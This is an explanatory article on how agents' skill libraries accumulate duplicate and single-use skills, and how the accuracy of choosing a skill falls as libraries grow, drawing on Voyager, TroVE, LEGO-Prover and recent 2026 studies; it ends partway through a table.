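# Bloat, redundancy and retrieval failure in agents' skill libraries

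## What a skill library is and how an agent uses one

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that a language-model agent stores outside the model and uses in later tasks. The agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal by taking an action, such as running code, editing a file or moving a character through a game, then reading the result and choosing the next action. By default, the agent starts each task with no memory of the last one. If it spent an hour yesterday working out how to start a company's test server, it will have to work that out again today unless it kept a record. A skill is such a record in a form the agent can use directly, either an executable function or a written procedure, sometimes with scripts attached.

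Research on the subject is new. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers that had appeared by the end of May 2026, of which two date from 2023 and 103 from 2026. Li distinguishes six senses of "skill" in these papers, including small trained add-ons to a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour) and plain records of past attempts. The two most common forms in the survey's table of representative systems are the function and the SKILL.md folder, named after the text file at its centre.

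A skill differs from a tool in who maintains it. An agent may write, revise, merge or delete skills as evidence comes in, whereas a tool, such as a web-search interface, is supplied from outside and the agent only decides when to call it. The same Python function can therefore be a tool in one system and a skill in another.

*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) defines a skill as a name, a description and a body. The agent sees only the name and description (together called "the description" from here on) when it chooses a skill, so choosing well depends on a few lines of text. The agent sees the body, which contains the full instructions, only after choosing. This definition simplifies an older one that also included conditions for when a skill applies and when it ends. With a written skill, the agent judges both for itself.

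### The life of a skill in Voyager

An early example is the agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which explores Minecraft with no fixed goal. In this game, the player gathers raw materials and turns them into better and better equipment. One call to the language model GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on the character's surroundings, belongings and past successes and failures. Another call writes a JavaScript function for the task, and the agent runs it in the game. If the function fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and the game's feedback and tries again, for up to four rounds. If a separate GPT-4 call judges from the character's state that the task is complete, the agent adds the function to its library.

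The prompt for writing descriptions contains a worked example, a function named mineCobblestone. It checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and, if there is none, calls another function, craftWoodenPickaxe. It then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, summarises such code in at most six sentences, without the function's name. An embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers, which serves as the function's key in the library.

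Suppose the agent later tries to build a furnace, which takes eight cobblestones. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager combines this with the current feedback from the game, turns the result into numbers in the same way, and fetches the five functions whose descriptions are the closest match. The code of all five goes into GPT-4's prompt, along with built-in commands such as mineBlock and craftItem. GPT-4 can call mineCobblestone from the new function, borrow from its code or ignore it. If the furnace function passes the check, it joins the library too, so later skills come to build on earlier ones.

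The reliability of the check depends on the model that makes it. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which the model did not recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

In the main exploration runs, the library made little difference at first. The agent needed an average of 6 prompting rounds to reach wooden tools with the library and 7 without it, and it reached stone tools slightly sooner without it. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. The gap was clearer when the researchers moved the agent to a fresh world with an empty inventory and set it four new tasks. With the library, a golden sword took 18 rounds instead of 30, a compass 18 instead of 26, a lava bucket 21 instead of 27, and a diamond pickaxe 19 instead of 36. The version without the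 library also failed to make the pickaxe in one of its three attempts. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that had solved none of the four tasks alone, succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts when given the library.

Three attempts per task is a small sample, though the difference is in the same direction on all four tasks. The comparison also doesn't show whether GPT-4 called the stored functions or only benefited from having working code in its prompt.

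### How embedding search finds a skill

Retrieval is a search outside the model that picks a few candidate skills from the library. Voyager uses embedding search. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text. The neural network that produces embeddings has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The search compares the query's embedding with the embedding of each skill's description.

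A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows and not on their lengths. Multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

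In an invented library of four skills, each embedding has only two numbers for simplicity. The task is to build a furnace from nothing, and its text has the embedding (4, 3), which has length √(16 + 9) = 5. The four skills' embeddings also have length 5, so each cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 5 × 5 = 25.

| Skill | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
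| craftFurnace | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 | yes |
| smeltRawIron | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / 25 | 0.80 | no |
| mineCobblestone | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / 25 | 0.60 | yes |
| catchFish | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / 25 | 0.00 | no |

Top-k search returns the k skills with the highest similarity. With k = 2, it returns craftFurnace and smeltRawIron. Smelting happens in a furnace, so the description of smeltRawIron resembles the task, but the skill doesn't help build one. Recall@k is the share of the needed skills that appear among the first k results. The task needs two skills and the first two results contain one of them, so Recall@2 is 1/2. The third result, mineCobblestone, is the other needed skill, so Recall@3 is 1. Researchers score a search method by averaging Recall@k over many queries. Raising k never lowers recall, but each extra result gives the model more text to read, and some of it will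 be irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's search on 309 samples. The right skill came first in 80.2% of them and was among the first five in 96.5%. (When each query has exactly one right answer, this accuracy is the same as Recall@k.) They concluded that the search was reliable, which seems fair for their setting, although they don't say how they decided which skill was right. The library from a run was also small, with at most 160 skills, because an exploration run lasted 160 prompting rounds and each new skill took at least one.

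A later Minecraft agent, *Odyssey* (2024), has 40 primitive skills and 183 that build on simpler ones. It indexes them in much the same way. A language model writes a description of each skill from its full code, and an embedding model encodes the description for the search.

### Skills as folders, loaded on demand

Coding agents have since adopted a different arrangement, in which each skill is a folder. The AI company Anthropic introduced it for its Claude models in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes the same kind of folder. According to an O'Reilly article, Microsoft adopted the standard in VS Code and GitHub within weeks.

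The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, in any layout the writer likes. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and materials such as templates. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its better version lists the operations (extracting text and tables, filling in forms, merging files) and the words in a user's request that should lead the agent to the skill.

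The agent loads these parts at different moments, a scheme that the standard calls progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a page of its developer documentation, follows a PDF skill through the process:

1. When a session starts, the descriptions of all installed skills go into the model's context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Each costs about 100 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
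2. A user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary. The request fits the description, so Claude reads SKILL.md, whose body should stay under 5,000 tokens.
3. The instructions point to a separate file on filling in forms. This task involves no form, and Claude leaves the file unread.
4. Claude carries out the task by the instructions. Had it needed one of the skill's scripts, it would have run the script and received only the output, so the code itself would have taken up no context.

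In Voyager, a search retrieved five functions from the library, and GPT-4 saw only those. With Agent Skills, the model sees the descriptions of all the skills and chooses among them itself, which is selection rather than retrieval. According to the Agent Skills developer guide, most implementations rely on the model's judgement and add no keyword matching. Users can also bypass the model's choice by naming a skill, typically with a slash command. A system can also combine the two methods by using a search to produce a shortlist and a model to select from it.

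People write many of these folders by hand, but agents can write them too. Anthropic advises users working on a task with Claude to have it record successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command /run-skill-generator gets a software project running from a clean environment and saves the install commands, settings and launch script as a skill in the project. Later sessions can then follow these steps without working them out again. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, creates skills in the same format as it works. According to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify, the agent may offer to save its approach after a complex task if it considers the solution novel enough to keep. This differs from Voyager's test, which was whether the function had accomplished the task.

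### What the design offers and what growth costs

Both forms leave the model's weights unchanged. Voyager used GPT-4 only through prompts, without retraining it. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and Wang and colleagues present the library as a way to reduce it. People can also read, correct or delete a skill, which they can't do with a change to the weights. Written skills can move from one model to another, and Li regards functions as portable between models that can call the same software environment.

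Redundancy is one problem that emerges as the library grows. Libraries collect near-duplicates, which do almost the same thing as an existing skill, and single-use skills, which the agent never uses again after the task that produced them. Voyager's prompt asked for generic, reusable functions, yet the published examples include mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0, catchFiveFishSafely and smeltFiveRawIronV2. The quantities in these names suggest that the skills may be too specific to reuse often, and the V2 suffix suggests that the library already held another version of that skill.

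An agent with a large library can also miss the skill it needs. For any given task, most of the skills in a large library are distractors, meaning skills that do not help with that task. More distractors make it more likely that a search ranks the right skill too low or that the model picks a similar but wrong one. Li interprets the evidence as showing that additions eventually bring in distractors faster than useful skills.

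Every listed description still takes up room in the context window in every session, whether or not the agent uses the skill. Claude Code and Codex both limit the list to a small share of the window and shorten descriptions when the list exceeds that limit. Shortening them can make the right skill harder to find because, as Anthropic warns, it may remove the keywords that would have matched the user's request.

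## How duplicate and single-use skills accumulate

Suppose that an agent answers questions about tables, and one question asks for the average price of apples. The agent writes a function that averages the column apple_price, gets the right answer and saves the function. If the library only ever adds skills, redundant ones build up as follows:

1. The agent wrote the skill from a single task, so the code contains that task's names and numbers. One task gives no sign of which of them will change in the next.
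2. Before saving, the agent tests whether the skill works. It doesn't look for an existing skill that does the same, and a duplicate of a working skill passes the test as easily as the original.
3. A later question asks for the average price of pears. If the search ranks the apple function too low, the agent can't tell this from having no such skill, and it writes another function.
4. No step removes anything, so both functions stay and compete for places in the next search result.

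A simple model can estimate how fast failed searches add copies. Suppose an agent meets the same need n times, its search misses the existing skill with probability m each time, and it writes a new skill after every miss. The library then holds 1 + m(n − 1) versions on average. Voyager's search left the right skill out of its top five in 3.5% of samples. At that rate, 100 occurrences would produce about 4.5 versions, compared with about 21 at a miss rate of 20%. In practice, m would change as the library grows. Each new version gives the search another chance to find one that works, but it can also push other skills out of the results.

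*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tracked how many skills agents held while they worked on machine-learning competitions and GPU programming problems. Without deletion or merging, the library grew throughout the run. Deletion kept it small, while merging only slowed its growth.

How many skills an agent accumulates, and how often it uses them, also depends on the underlying model. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex across five domains but called its skills less often. The paper concludes that GPT-4o saves narrow fragments, while GPT-5.3-Codex combines several experiences into one procedure. This is plausible, but GPT-4o may also have been worse at noticing when a saved skill applied.

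A single skill can also become bloated, which a count of skills doesn't show. *FederatedSkill* (2026) followed a written skill for capacity planning in Excel that an agent kept revising. After the sixth round failed, the agent pasted the same warnings under several headings and added constants from earlier attempts and redundant checklist items. The seventh round succeeded, so some of the new text may have helped, but the agent never consolidated the old text. In *SkillZip* (2026), skills grew over five rounds of revision to 5.6 times their initial length on a tool-calling benchmark, 3.1 times on mathematics and 6.7 times on spreadsheets. The agent has to process all of that text each time it loads the skill.

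### Four kinds of redundancy

How much text redundant skills share determines how easily a program can find them. The examples below all compute an average from a table stored as a list of rows.

The simplest case is identical text. Here the library holds the same function in two folders:

```python
# in skills/017/ and again in skills/204/
def column_mean(rows, name):
    values = [row[name] for row in rows]
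    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that another developer's repository contains an unchanged copy of Anthropic's 20,056-character skill for Word documents.

Near-identical text differs in a few names or lines, which is enough to change the hash:

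```python
def mean_of_column(table, col):
    values = [r[col] for r in table]
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

In one pair of skills from Zhu and colleagues, the files are about 17,000 characters long and differ only by an added line that gives the skill's category. In another pair, a developer added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill and left the original workflow unchanged.

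Two skills can also perform the same function in different words:

```python
import pandas as pd

def average_field(records, field):
    return pd.DataFrame(records)[field].mean()
```

On a table of numbers with no missing values, this skill gives the same result as column_mean, though the two have hardly a word in common. If values are missing, the results can differ, because pandas, a Python library for tables, skips them. Skills like these may be interchangeable for most tasks but not all.

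Finally, a skill can be a special case of a more general one:

```python
def mean_apple_price(rows):
    values = [row["apple_price"] for row in rows]
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

A function that only averages the "apple_price" column is unnecessary if the library also has column_mean, which does the same job when called with "apple_price". The narrower function can't replace column_mean, so a library that keeps only one of them has to keep column_mean. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) drew three functions at random from the final libraries of TroVE, a system that collects Python functions while it answers questions. One of them was is_multiple_of_12, which tests only for divisibility by 12.

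### Functions written for one problem each

*TROVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), which introduced the system of the same name, also shows how many functions a model writes when it can't reuse any. It compares the system with a baseline called INSTANCE, in which the model handles each question independently, writing new functions and a solution that calls them. A simpler baseline, PRIMITIVE, solves the questions with Python's built-in functions and a few supplied ones, such as those in pandas. The model was CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small model for writing code.

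| Dataset | Questions | Functions written | Accuracy with them (INSTANCE) | Accuracy without them (PRIMITIVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP (word problems on small tables) | 5,376 | 3,175 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| WTQ (Wikipedia tables) | 4,344 | 537 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| HiTab (tables with nested headings) | 1,574 | 31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 12,578 | 395 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

On TabMWP the model produced about three functions for every five questions, although many of the questions need only routine quantities such as a mean. TroVE, which shares functions between questions and trims those it rarely uses, ended with ten functions on the same dataset. Wang, Neubig and Fried also cite a large count from a bigger model, GPT-4, which made 4,595 tools on TabMWP using CREATOR, an earlier tool-writing method.

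INSTANCE's lower accuracy more likely arose because writing a function first gives a weak model another chance to make a mistake. Wang, Neubig and Fried suggest that the large number of low-value functions confused the model, but by their own description INSTANCE shares nothing between questions, so the model never had to choose among the 3,175 functions. For the image questions, they suspect that most of the functions were invalid. The extra step doesn't always lower accuracy, since INSTANCE beat PRIMITIVE in all seven subjects of MATH, a set of competition problems. The TabMWP result is therefore good evidence that functions pile up when a model writes them question by question, but it doesn't show that a crowded library lowers accuracy.

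Single-use functions also took people longer to check. Six people judged whether solutions to 100 WTQ questions were correct. They took 30.7 seconds per solution with INSTANCE and 25.5 with PRIMITIVE, but they were right more often with INSTANCE (88% versus 77%).

### LEGO-Prover's unused lemmas

INSTANCE rules out reuse by design. LEGO-Prover keeps one library for all its problems and tries to make the skills in it more general, but they too were almost never used beyond the problem they came from. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, can verify. Its skills are lemmas, small theorems that help to prove larger ones. The test problems come from miniF2F, a set of 488 at high-school competition level.

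Two processes share the library. The first, the prover, breaks an informal proof into steps and proposes lemmas that might help, which the system stores as requests. An embedding search then fetches up to six verified lemmas from the library, and ChatGPT writes a formal proof with these in its prompt. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass join the library, and the statements of those that fail become new requests. The system attempts each problem up to 100 times.

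According to the LEGO-Prover paper, the prover's lemmas mostly fit only the problem at hand. The second process, the evolver, is meant to correct this. It tries to prove the outstanding requests, and it rewrites existing lemmas in one of four directions, for instance by turning constants into parameters. It adds a new lemma only if Isabelle accepts the proof and the text isn't too similar to that of an existing lemma. LEGO-Prover thus has a check for duplicates and a way to generalise lemmas, both of which the agent in the apple example lacked.

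The library still grew to 22,532 lemmas. The prover produced only 10.8% of them, while 38.2% came from solving requests and 51.1% from rewriting other lemmas. Just over half of the library therefore consists of deliberate variants, which pass the duplicate check as long as their wording differs enough.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reused lemmas in the released logs, which cover 495 solutions across four test runs. The prompts that led to these solutions contained 1,233 different lemmas, about 6% of the library. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. If a matching name is enough to count as reuse, the total rises to six, again with no lemma in more than two solutions.

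The logs contain only the final attempts on problems that LEGO-Prover solved. They omit failed attempts and the evolver's work, where a lemma might have helped to produce another lemma. The 6% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 495 prompts had room for about 2,500 lemmas at most (six per prompt on half of the problems and four on the other half). The reuse count is stronger evidence because it concerns lemmas that did reach the prover.

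The original paper reports more favourably that retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of 135 solved problems, and that in about half of those the prover copied a lemma directly. The two findings are compatible, because a lemma can help with one problem without being reusable in others. For example, one problem asks for the smallest value of (xy − 1)² + (x + y)², which expands to x² + y² + x²y² + 1. One of the lemmas the search returned, named step3, states that x² + y² + x²y² + 1 ≥ 1, and the prover copied it exactly. This inequality is the last step of the proof, and the lemma's name suggests that it came from an earlier attempt at the same problem.

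Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, then ran LEGO-Prover with newer models. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared in two solutions. One lemma's name appeared in two, but in a faulty step that an automatic correction later replaced. To detect looser borrowing, the researchers measured how much of a lemma's text appeared in the same order in a solution. Solutions resembled the lemmas in their prompts more than other lemmas from the library, which is a sign of use. This difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled two solutions. They concluded that the system learns lemmas too specific to use on other problems.

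A lemma from their 2026 paper shows what "too specific" means. It states that the product of (2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k)), for k from 0 to n − 1, equals 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n). The prover reproduced it almost exactly in one proof, but it will be useful in few other problems. Replacing 3 and 2 with any numbers a and b gives a more general identity, in which the product times (a − b) equals a^(2^n) − b^(2^n). The evolver can make this kind of change, but the stored lemma still had the constants from the original problem.

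Skills may be rarely reused partly because competition problems vary widely, and many of them may share no useful lemma. On TabMWP, where the same types of question recur, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that TroVE often reused simple functions such as sum_column.

### Duplicates in public collections

Agents can also install skills from collections that other people have published, and these contain many copies. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited their own collection of 216,938 skills. A language-model pipeline wrote 114,565 of them from journal articles, code repositories and other sources. The rest came from public GitHub repositories and ClawHub, a marketplace for skills.

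The audit splits each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words. It then compares the sets of shingles A and B from two skills by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "Read the table and return the mean of the chosen column" has 11 words, which give 7 five-word shingles. Replacing "chosen" with "selected" changes 2 of them, so the two versions share 5 of 9 distinct shingles and their Jaccard similarity, J, is about 0.56. A one-word change lowers J less in longer texts. In the middle of a 400-word skill, it leaves J at about 0.98.

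Comparing every pair directly would take about 23.5 billion comparisons. MinHash is a shortcut that puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a skill's shingles comes first. The probability that two skills have the same first shingle equals their Jaccard similarity, J. Sha and colleagues repeated this with 128 random orders and estimated J as the share of orders in which the two skills' first shingles matched. They also used locality-sensitive hashing to limit the comparison to pairs whose records already matched in part.

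With a threshold of 0.8, the audit found that 24,988 skills (11.5%) had a near-duplicate. An exact comparison found that 9,831 (4.5%) had the same text as another skill. The near-duplicates were very unevenly distributed:

| Part of the collection | Skills | Share with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the pipeline | 114,565 | at most 0.01% |
| GitHub, found by code search | 90,052 | 26.9% |
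| GitHub, curated selection | 932 | 65.0% |
| ClawHub | 11,389 | 5.4% |

The curated selection had the highest duplicate rate, probably because people copy popular skills most. A skill for PowerPoint files appeared word for word in 41 repositories. Other groups of duplicates were unfilled templates or placeholder files whose body was only an instruction to follow another file. These rates describe copying between people, so they don't predict how many duplicates an agent will create by writing a skill again when its search misses the existing one.

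Text overlap can't detect a skill that does the same thing in different words. "Compute the average value for a given field across all records" shares no five-word run with the sentence about the chosen column, so J is 0. A model that reads two guides to the same procedure may word it differently each time, so the near-zero rate for the pipeline's skills is weak evidence that they are distinct. A similarity score also can't show that one skill is a special case of another, even when their texts are close. The threshold is strict enough that it could miss a copy with new file names and constants, since changing nine well-spaced words in a 400-word skill brings J just below 0.8. Sha and colleagues therefore present their figure as a lower bound.

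Zhu and colleagues measured this blind spot on 150 pairs of related skills, some from real copies and some they altered themselves. A version of MinHash that compares runs of five characters found every identical or relabelled pair and 94% of those with partial edits. It found only 19% of the pairs that implemented the same function in substantially different ways. Their own detector, which scores descriptions, instructions and code separately and combines the scores, found 81% of these.

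That detector placed 66.8% of 137,470 skills from a public registry in at least one pair of related skills, while only 14.6% were exact duplicates. The researchers estimate that the registry contains just 56,043 distinct skills, but this estimate is doubtful because it counts all skills linked by a chain of similar pairs as one. The largest such group contains 61,651 skills and accounts for about three-quarters of the supposed redundancy, yet so many skills are unlikely to all do the same thing.

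Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills*, found that 46.3% of 40,285 marketplace listings shared a name with another listing, ignoring capitalization and special characters. This figure may include skills that do different things under the same name, and it excludes renamed copies.

Ling, Zhong and Huang tried using embeddings of names and descriptions to catch paraphrased skills, but could not reliably separate duplicates from loosely related skills. Sha and colleagues tested seven embedding models on their collection, counting two skills as duplicates when their cosine similarity reached 0.9. Depending on the model, this flagged between 49% and 93% of all skills. When the researchers read the flagged pairs, they found skills on related topics that did different things.

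## Choosing a skill from a list as the list grows

An agent whose skills are stored in folders chooses from a list of their descriptions. Running the whole task is a poor test of this choice, because a capable agent can finish without the right skill and a weak one can fail with it. Researchers therefore also test selection alone, by giving the model a task and N descriptions and asking it to name a skill without carrying out the task.

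### A library of invented skills

An experiment from January 2026 used a pool of 200 short, invented skills in eight domains, such as mathematics and translation. Each domain has five categories of five skills. A typical entry is "Calculate Sum: Add all numbers together and return the total." The researcher drew libraries of 5 to 200 skills from this pool, chose skills from each library as right answers, and used a template to generate a request for each, such as a request to add some numbers. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, then read the request and the whole list. They had to reply with only the skill's identifier, so they could not reason in writing first.

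Both models scored above 90% with up to 20 skills. Accuracy declined steadily beyond about 30 skills and reached roughly 20% at 200. The paper fits this curve to the results:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy in a very small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o, α is 0.98, κ is 83.5 and γ is 1.56. With 100 skills, (N/κ)^γ is (100/83.5)^1.56, or about 1.32, so the predicted accuracy is 0.98 / (1 + 1.32), or about 0.42. GPT-4o-mini has nearly the same curve (α = 0.96, κ = 91.8, γ = 1.72).

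| Skills in the list | GPT-4o, fitted accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Li's survey calls the January paper's experiment the clearest controlled test of library size, but reports much higher accuracy for it than the paper does, including 78% at 128 skills and 64% at 256. The paper tested neither size and measured about 20% at 200 skills.

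### Is the drop a phase transition?

The fitted curve is too smooth to call the decline a phase transition, as the paper does. Physicists use that term for abrupt changes such as the freezing of water. Even at the curve's steepest point, about 32 skills, each additional skill lowers accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. The library would have to grow from about 20 skills to about 340 for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10% of its maximum. The paper points to γ being greater than 1, but this only means that the curve starts flat before it bends downward.

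The measured accuracies bend a little more sharply than the fitted curves. At 20 skills the models scored about 95%, compared with 88% or 89% on the curves. The point where the decline begins, between 20 and 30 skills in this test, is more useful to a library's maintainer than κ, because by the time a library reaches κ the model is choosing wrongly about half the time.

The paper attributes the decline to a capacity limit, by analogy with human working memory. The make-up of the library suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always recognises the right category but can only guess among the skills in it, and each skill is the right answer to one task. In a category of five skills, the model has a one-in-five chance on each of five tasks, so it gets one right on average. The same average holds for a category of any size, so the model's expected accuracy across the library is the number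 of categories divided by the number of skills.

The full library has 40 categories and 200 skills, so guessing of this kind would give 20% accuracy, about what both models scored. A random draw of 100 skills covers about 39 categories, which would give 39%. The same calculation gives 61% for 50 skills and 83% for 20, so it reproduces most of the curve without assuming any limit on capacity.

The calculation shows that accuracy could fall this far because similar skills accumulate, even if the model can handle the number of descriptions. It doesn't prove that the models were guessing, because they did better than it predicts in small libraries and the paper describes each request as pointing to exactly one skill.

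### Similar skills and longer lists

A second experiment in the January paper separates the effect of similar skills from the effect of list length. It starts with 5 to 20 clearly different skills and gives each zero, one or two competitors with similar descriptions. With no competitors, both models chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%, and two lowered it by 17 to 63%. In the most direct comparison, which kept the list at 20 entries, replacing 20 distinct skills with 10 pairs of similar ones lowered accuracy by 18 to 30%.

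How much harm these errors would do depends on what the competitors do. The paper's main example of a competitor is a skill that computes an average, which would give the wrong answer to a request for a sum. Its appendix, however, lists "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" as competitors of "Calculate Sum". An agent that picked either would still return the right sum, but the test would count the choice as an error.

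If all competitors were interchangeable in this way, a model could only guess, and would score about 50% with one competitor and 33% with two. With ten base skills and two competitors each, GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, close to chance. GPT-4o scored 70%, so it had some basis for preferring the expected skill. The experiment is good evidence that models can't reliably pick out one of several near-duplicates, but weaker evidence about how often they choose a skill that fails.

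A third experiment tested whether longer instructions make the choice harder. The researcher added each skill's instructions to the list, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens, with libraries of 10 to 150 skills. Accuracy was much the same for all three lengths, even though at 150 skills the longest version adds about 45,000 tokens and the shortest about 4,500. However, the instructions came from simple templates, and the researcher acknowledges that they may have been too easy to ignore. Real instructions might contain exceptions or overlap with those of other skills.

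### Choosing in two steps

Hierarchical routing groups the skills so that a model makes two small choices instead of one large one. The first prompt lists groups, such as "Summation" and "Email Writing", and the model names one. The second prompt lists only the skills in that group. The January paper tested this with 4 to 40 groups of three near-synonymous skills each, or 12 to 120 skills.

In libraries of 60 skills or more, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% with a single list to between 83% and 85%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 63% to about 72%. Dividing the skills by domain worked about as well as using groups designed to keep confusable skills together, but in the paper's library the domains already matched the clusters of similar skills. Real collections may not divide so neatly. If the model chooses the wrong group in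 the first step, the right skill is not among its options in the second.

The results don't show why two steps helped. In the second step, the model still has to choose among near-synonyms, which is the hard part of the task, and the weaker model ended up outperforming the stronger one. The order of the options may have contributed. In the published example of the second prompt, the expected skill is the first of three, so a model that tends to pick the first option would score well.

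The same test also shows that a model's κ depends on the library used to fit it. The curve fitted to the first library predicts 35% for GPT-4o at 120 skills, but GPT-4o scored about 63% here with a single list of 120. The models and the form of the question were the same, so the difference must come from the skills and requests. A maintainer therefore can't treat 83.5 as GPT-4o's limit for another library.

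### A logarithmic law for real skills

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, tested 15 models on 1,141 real skills and collected more than three million decisions about which skill to choose or how to carry it out. They found that the accuracy of a single choice falls with the logarithm of library size:

accuracy = a − b · log N

The slope b differs from model to model. Under this law, selection accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points each time the library doubles, so going from 10 to 20 skills lowers it as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Each added skill lowers accuracy by less as the library grows, and the decline doesn't begin at any particular size.

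For GPT-4o, the January curve loses about 6 points between 10 and 20 skills, 14 between 20 and 40, 24 between 40 and 80, and 25 between 80 and 160. Under a logarithmic law, every doubling would lose the same number of points, but here only the last two losses are nearly equal. Plotted against the logarithm of N, the January formula is an S-shaped curve with an almost straight middle, so both formulas can fit the same data if the library sizes all fall in that middle part. They must differ at the extremes, because a logarithmic line eventually falls below zero and the S-shaped curve never does.

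A close fit therefore can't show which law is right. Chen and colleagues report an R² above 0.97 for every model. R² is the share of variation in accuracy that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The January paper's fits have an R² of 0.968 for GPT-4o and 0.978 for GPT-4o-mini.

The two papers also used different skills and models. The January skills come in sets of five per category, so a larger random library soon contains several from the same category. Real skills vary more, so the number of close competitors may grow more slowly. The January test used two models from 2024, while Chen and colleagues used 15 that they describe as frontier models. Because both the skills and the models changed, comparing the papers can't show how much either contributed to the difference in results.

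Chen and colleagues found that when a task needs several skills, an agent's chance of choosing them all correctly is roughly the product of its chances for each choice, as long as it hasn't yet carried out any of the steps. At 90% per choice, an agent would pick all three skills correctly about 73% of the time in a three-skill task. Carrying out the earlier steps correctly can improve difficult later choices by a factor of about four, perhaps because the results clarify what the task needs next.

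### Skills that capture other skills' requests

The kind of error also changes as the library grows. In the progression Chen and colleagues describe, models first confuse the right skill with similar ones, then start choosing skills from other families. Finally, they choose very general skills, which the paper calls "black-hole skills", for requests that belong to more specific ones.

Suppose a user wants to fill in a PDF form. In a small library, the model might choose a skill for extracting text from PDFs. In a larger one, it might choose a skill for filling in web forms, and in an even larger one, a skill described as "Helps with documents and office tasks". That description fits this request and hundreds of others, and it doesn't specify when to use a different skill.

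Chen and colleagues used their laws to guide an optimization that raised accuracy on held-out choices from 71.3% to 91.7%. Capture, where a wrong skill hijacks a request, fell from 22.4% to 4.1%. If both rates refer to the same choices and every hijack counts as an error, the drop in capture explains about nine-tenths of the accuracy gain. Pass rates on two agent benchmarks also rose, from 49.3% to 61.6% on one and from 28.4% to 34.5% on the other.

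Chen and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the library as well as the model, including how finely the library divides its skills and which ones it shows. Library maintainers therefore can't assume that broader skills are always safer. A broad skill can replace several narrow skills that compete with each other, but if its description is too vague, it may also be chosen for requests that belong to skills it wasn't meant to replace.

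### Tests on newer models

*SkillCoach* (2026) measured how many distractors it takes to disrupt selection in more recent models. The models could list, search and open real skill documents before naming the skills they would use, if any. According to *The Router Within* (2026), choosing from a list is hard because the model has to spread its attention over every skill and because the short summaries omit much of what the choice depends on. Opening the documents removes the second difficulty, so the *SkillCoach* task is easier in that respect than choosing from descriptions alone.

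The test scores each choice by F1, which combines the share of chosen skills that are right with the share of right skills that the model chose. If a task needs two skills and the model picks one of them and a wrong one, its F1 is 0.5. *SkillCoach* defines degradation as a lasting drop in F1 of at least 0.10 from the score without distractors. Its threshold for collapse is close to total failure. At the point of collapse, the models that collapsed found none of the right skills in 80% of cases.

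| Model | Distractors at degradation | Distractors at collapse | F1 with 50 unrelated distractors | F1 with 50 very similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
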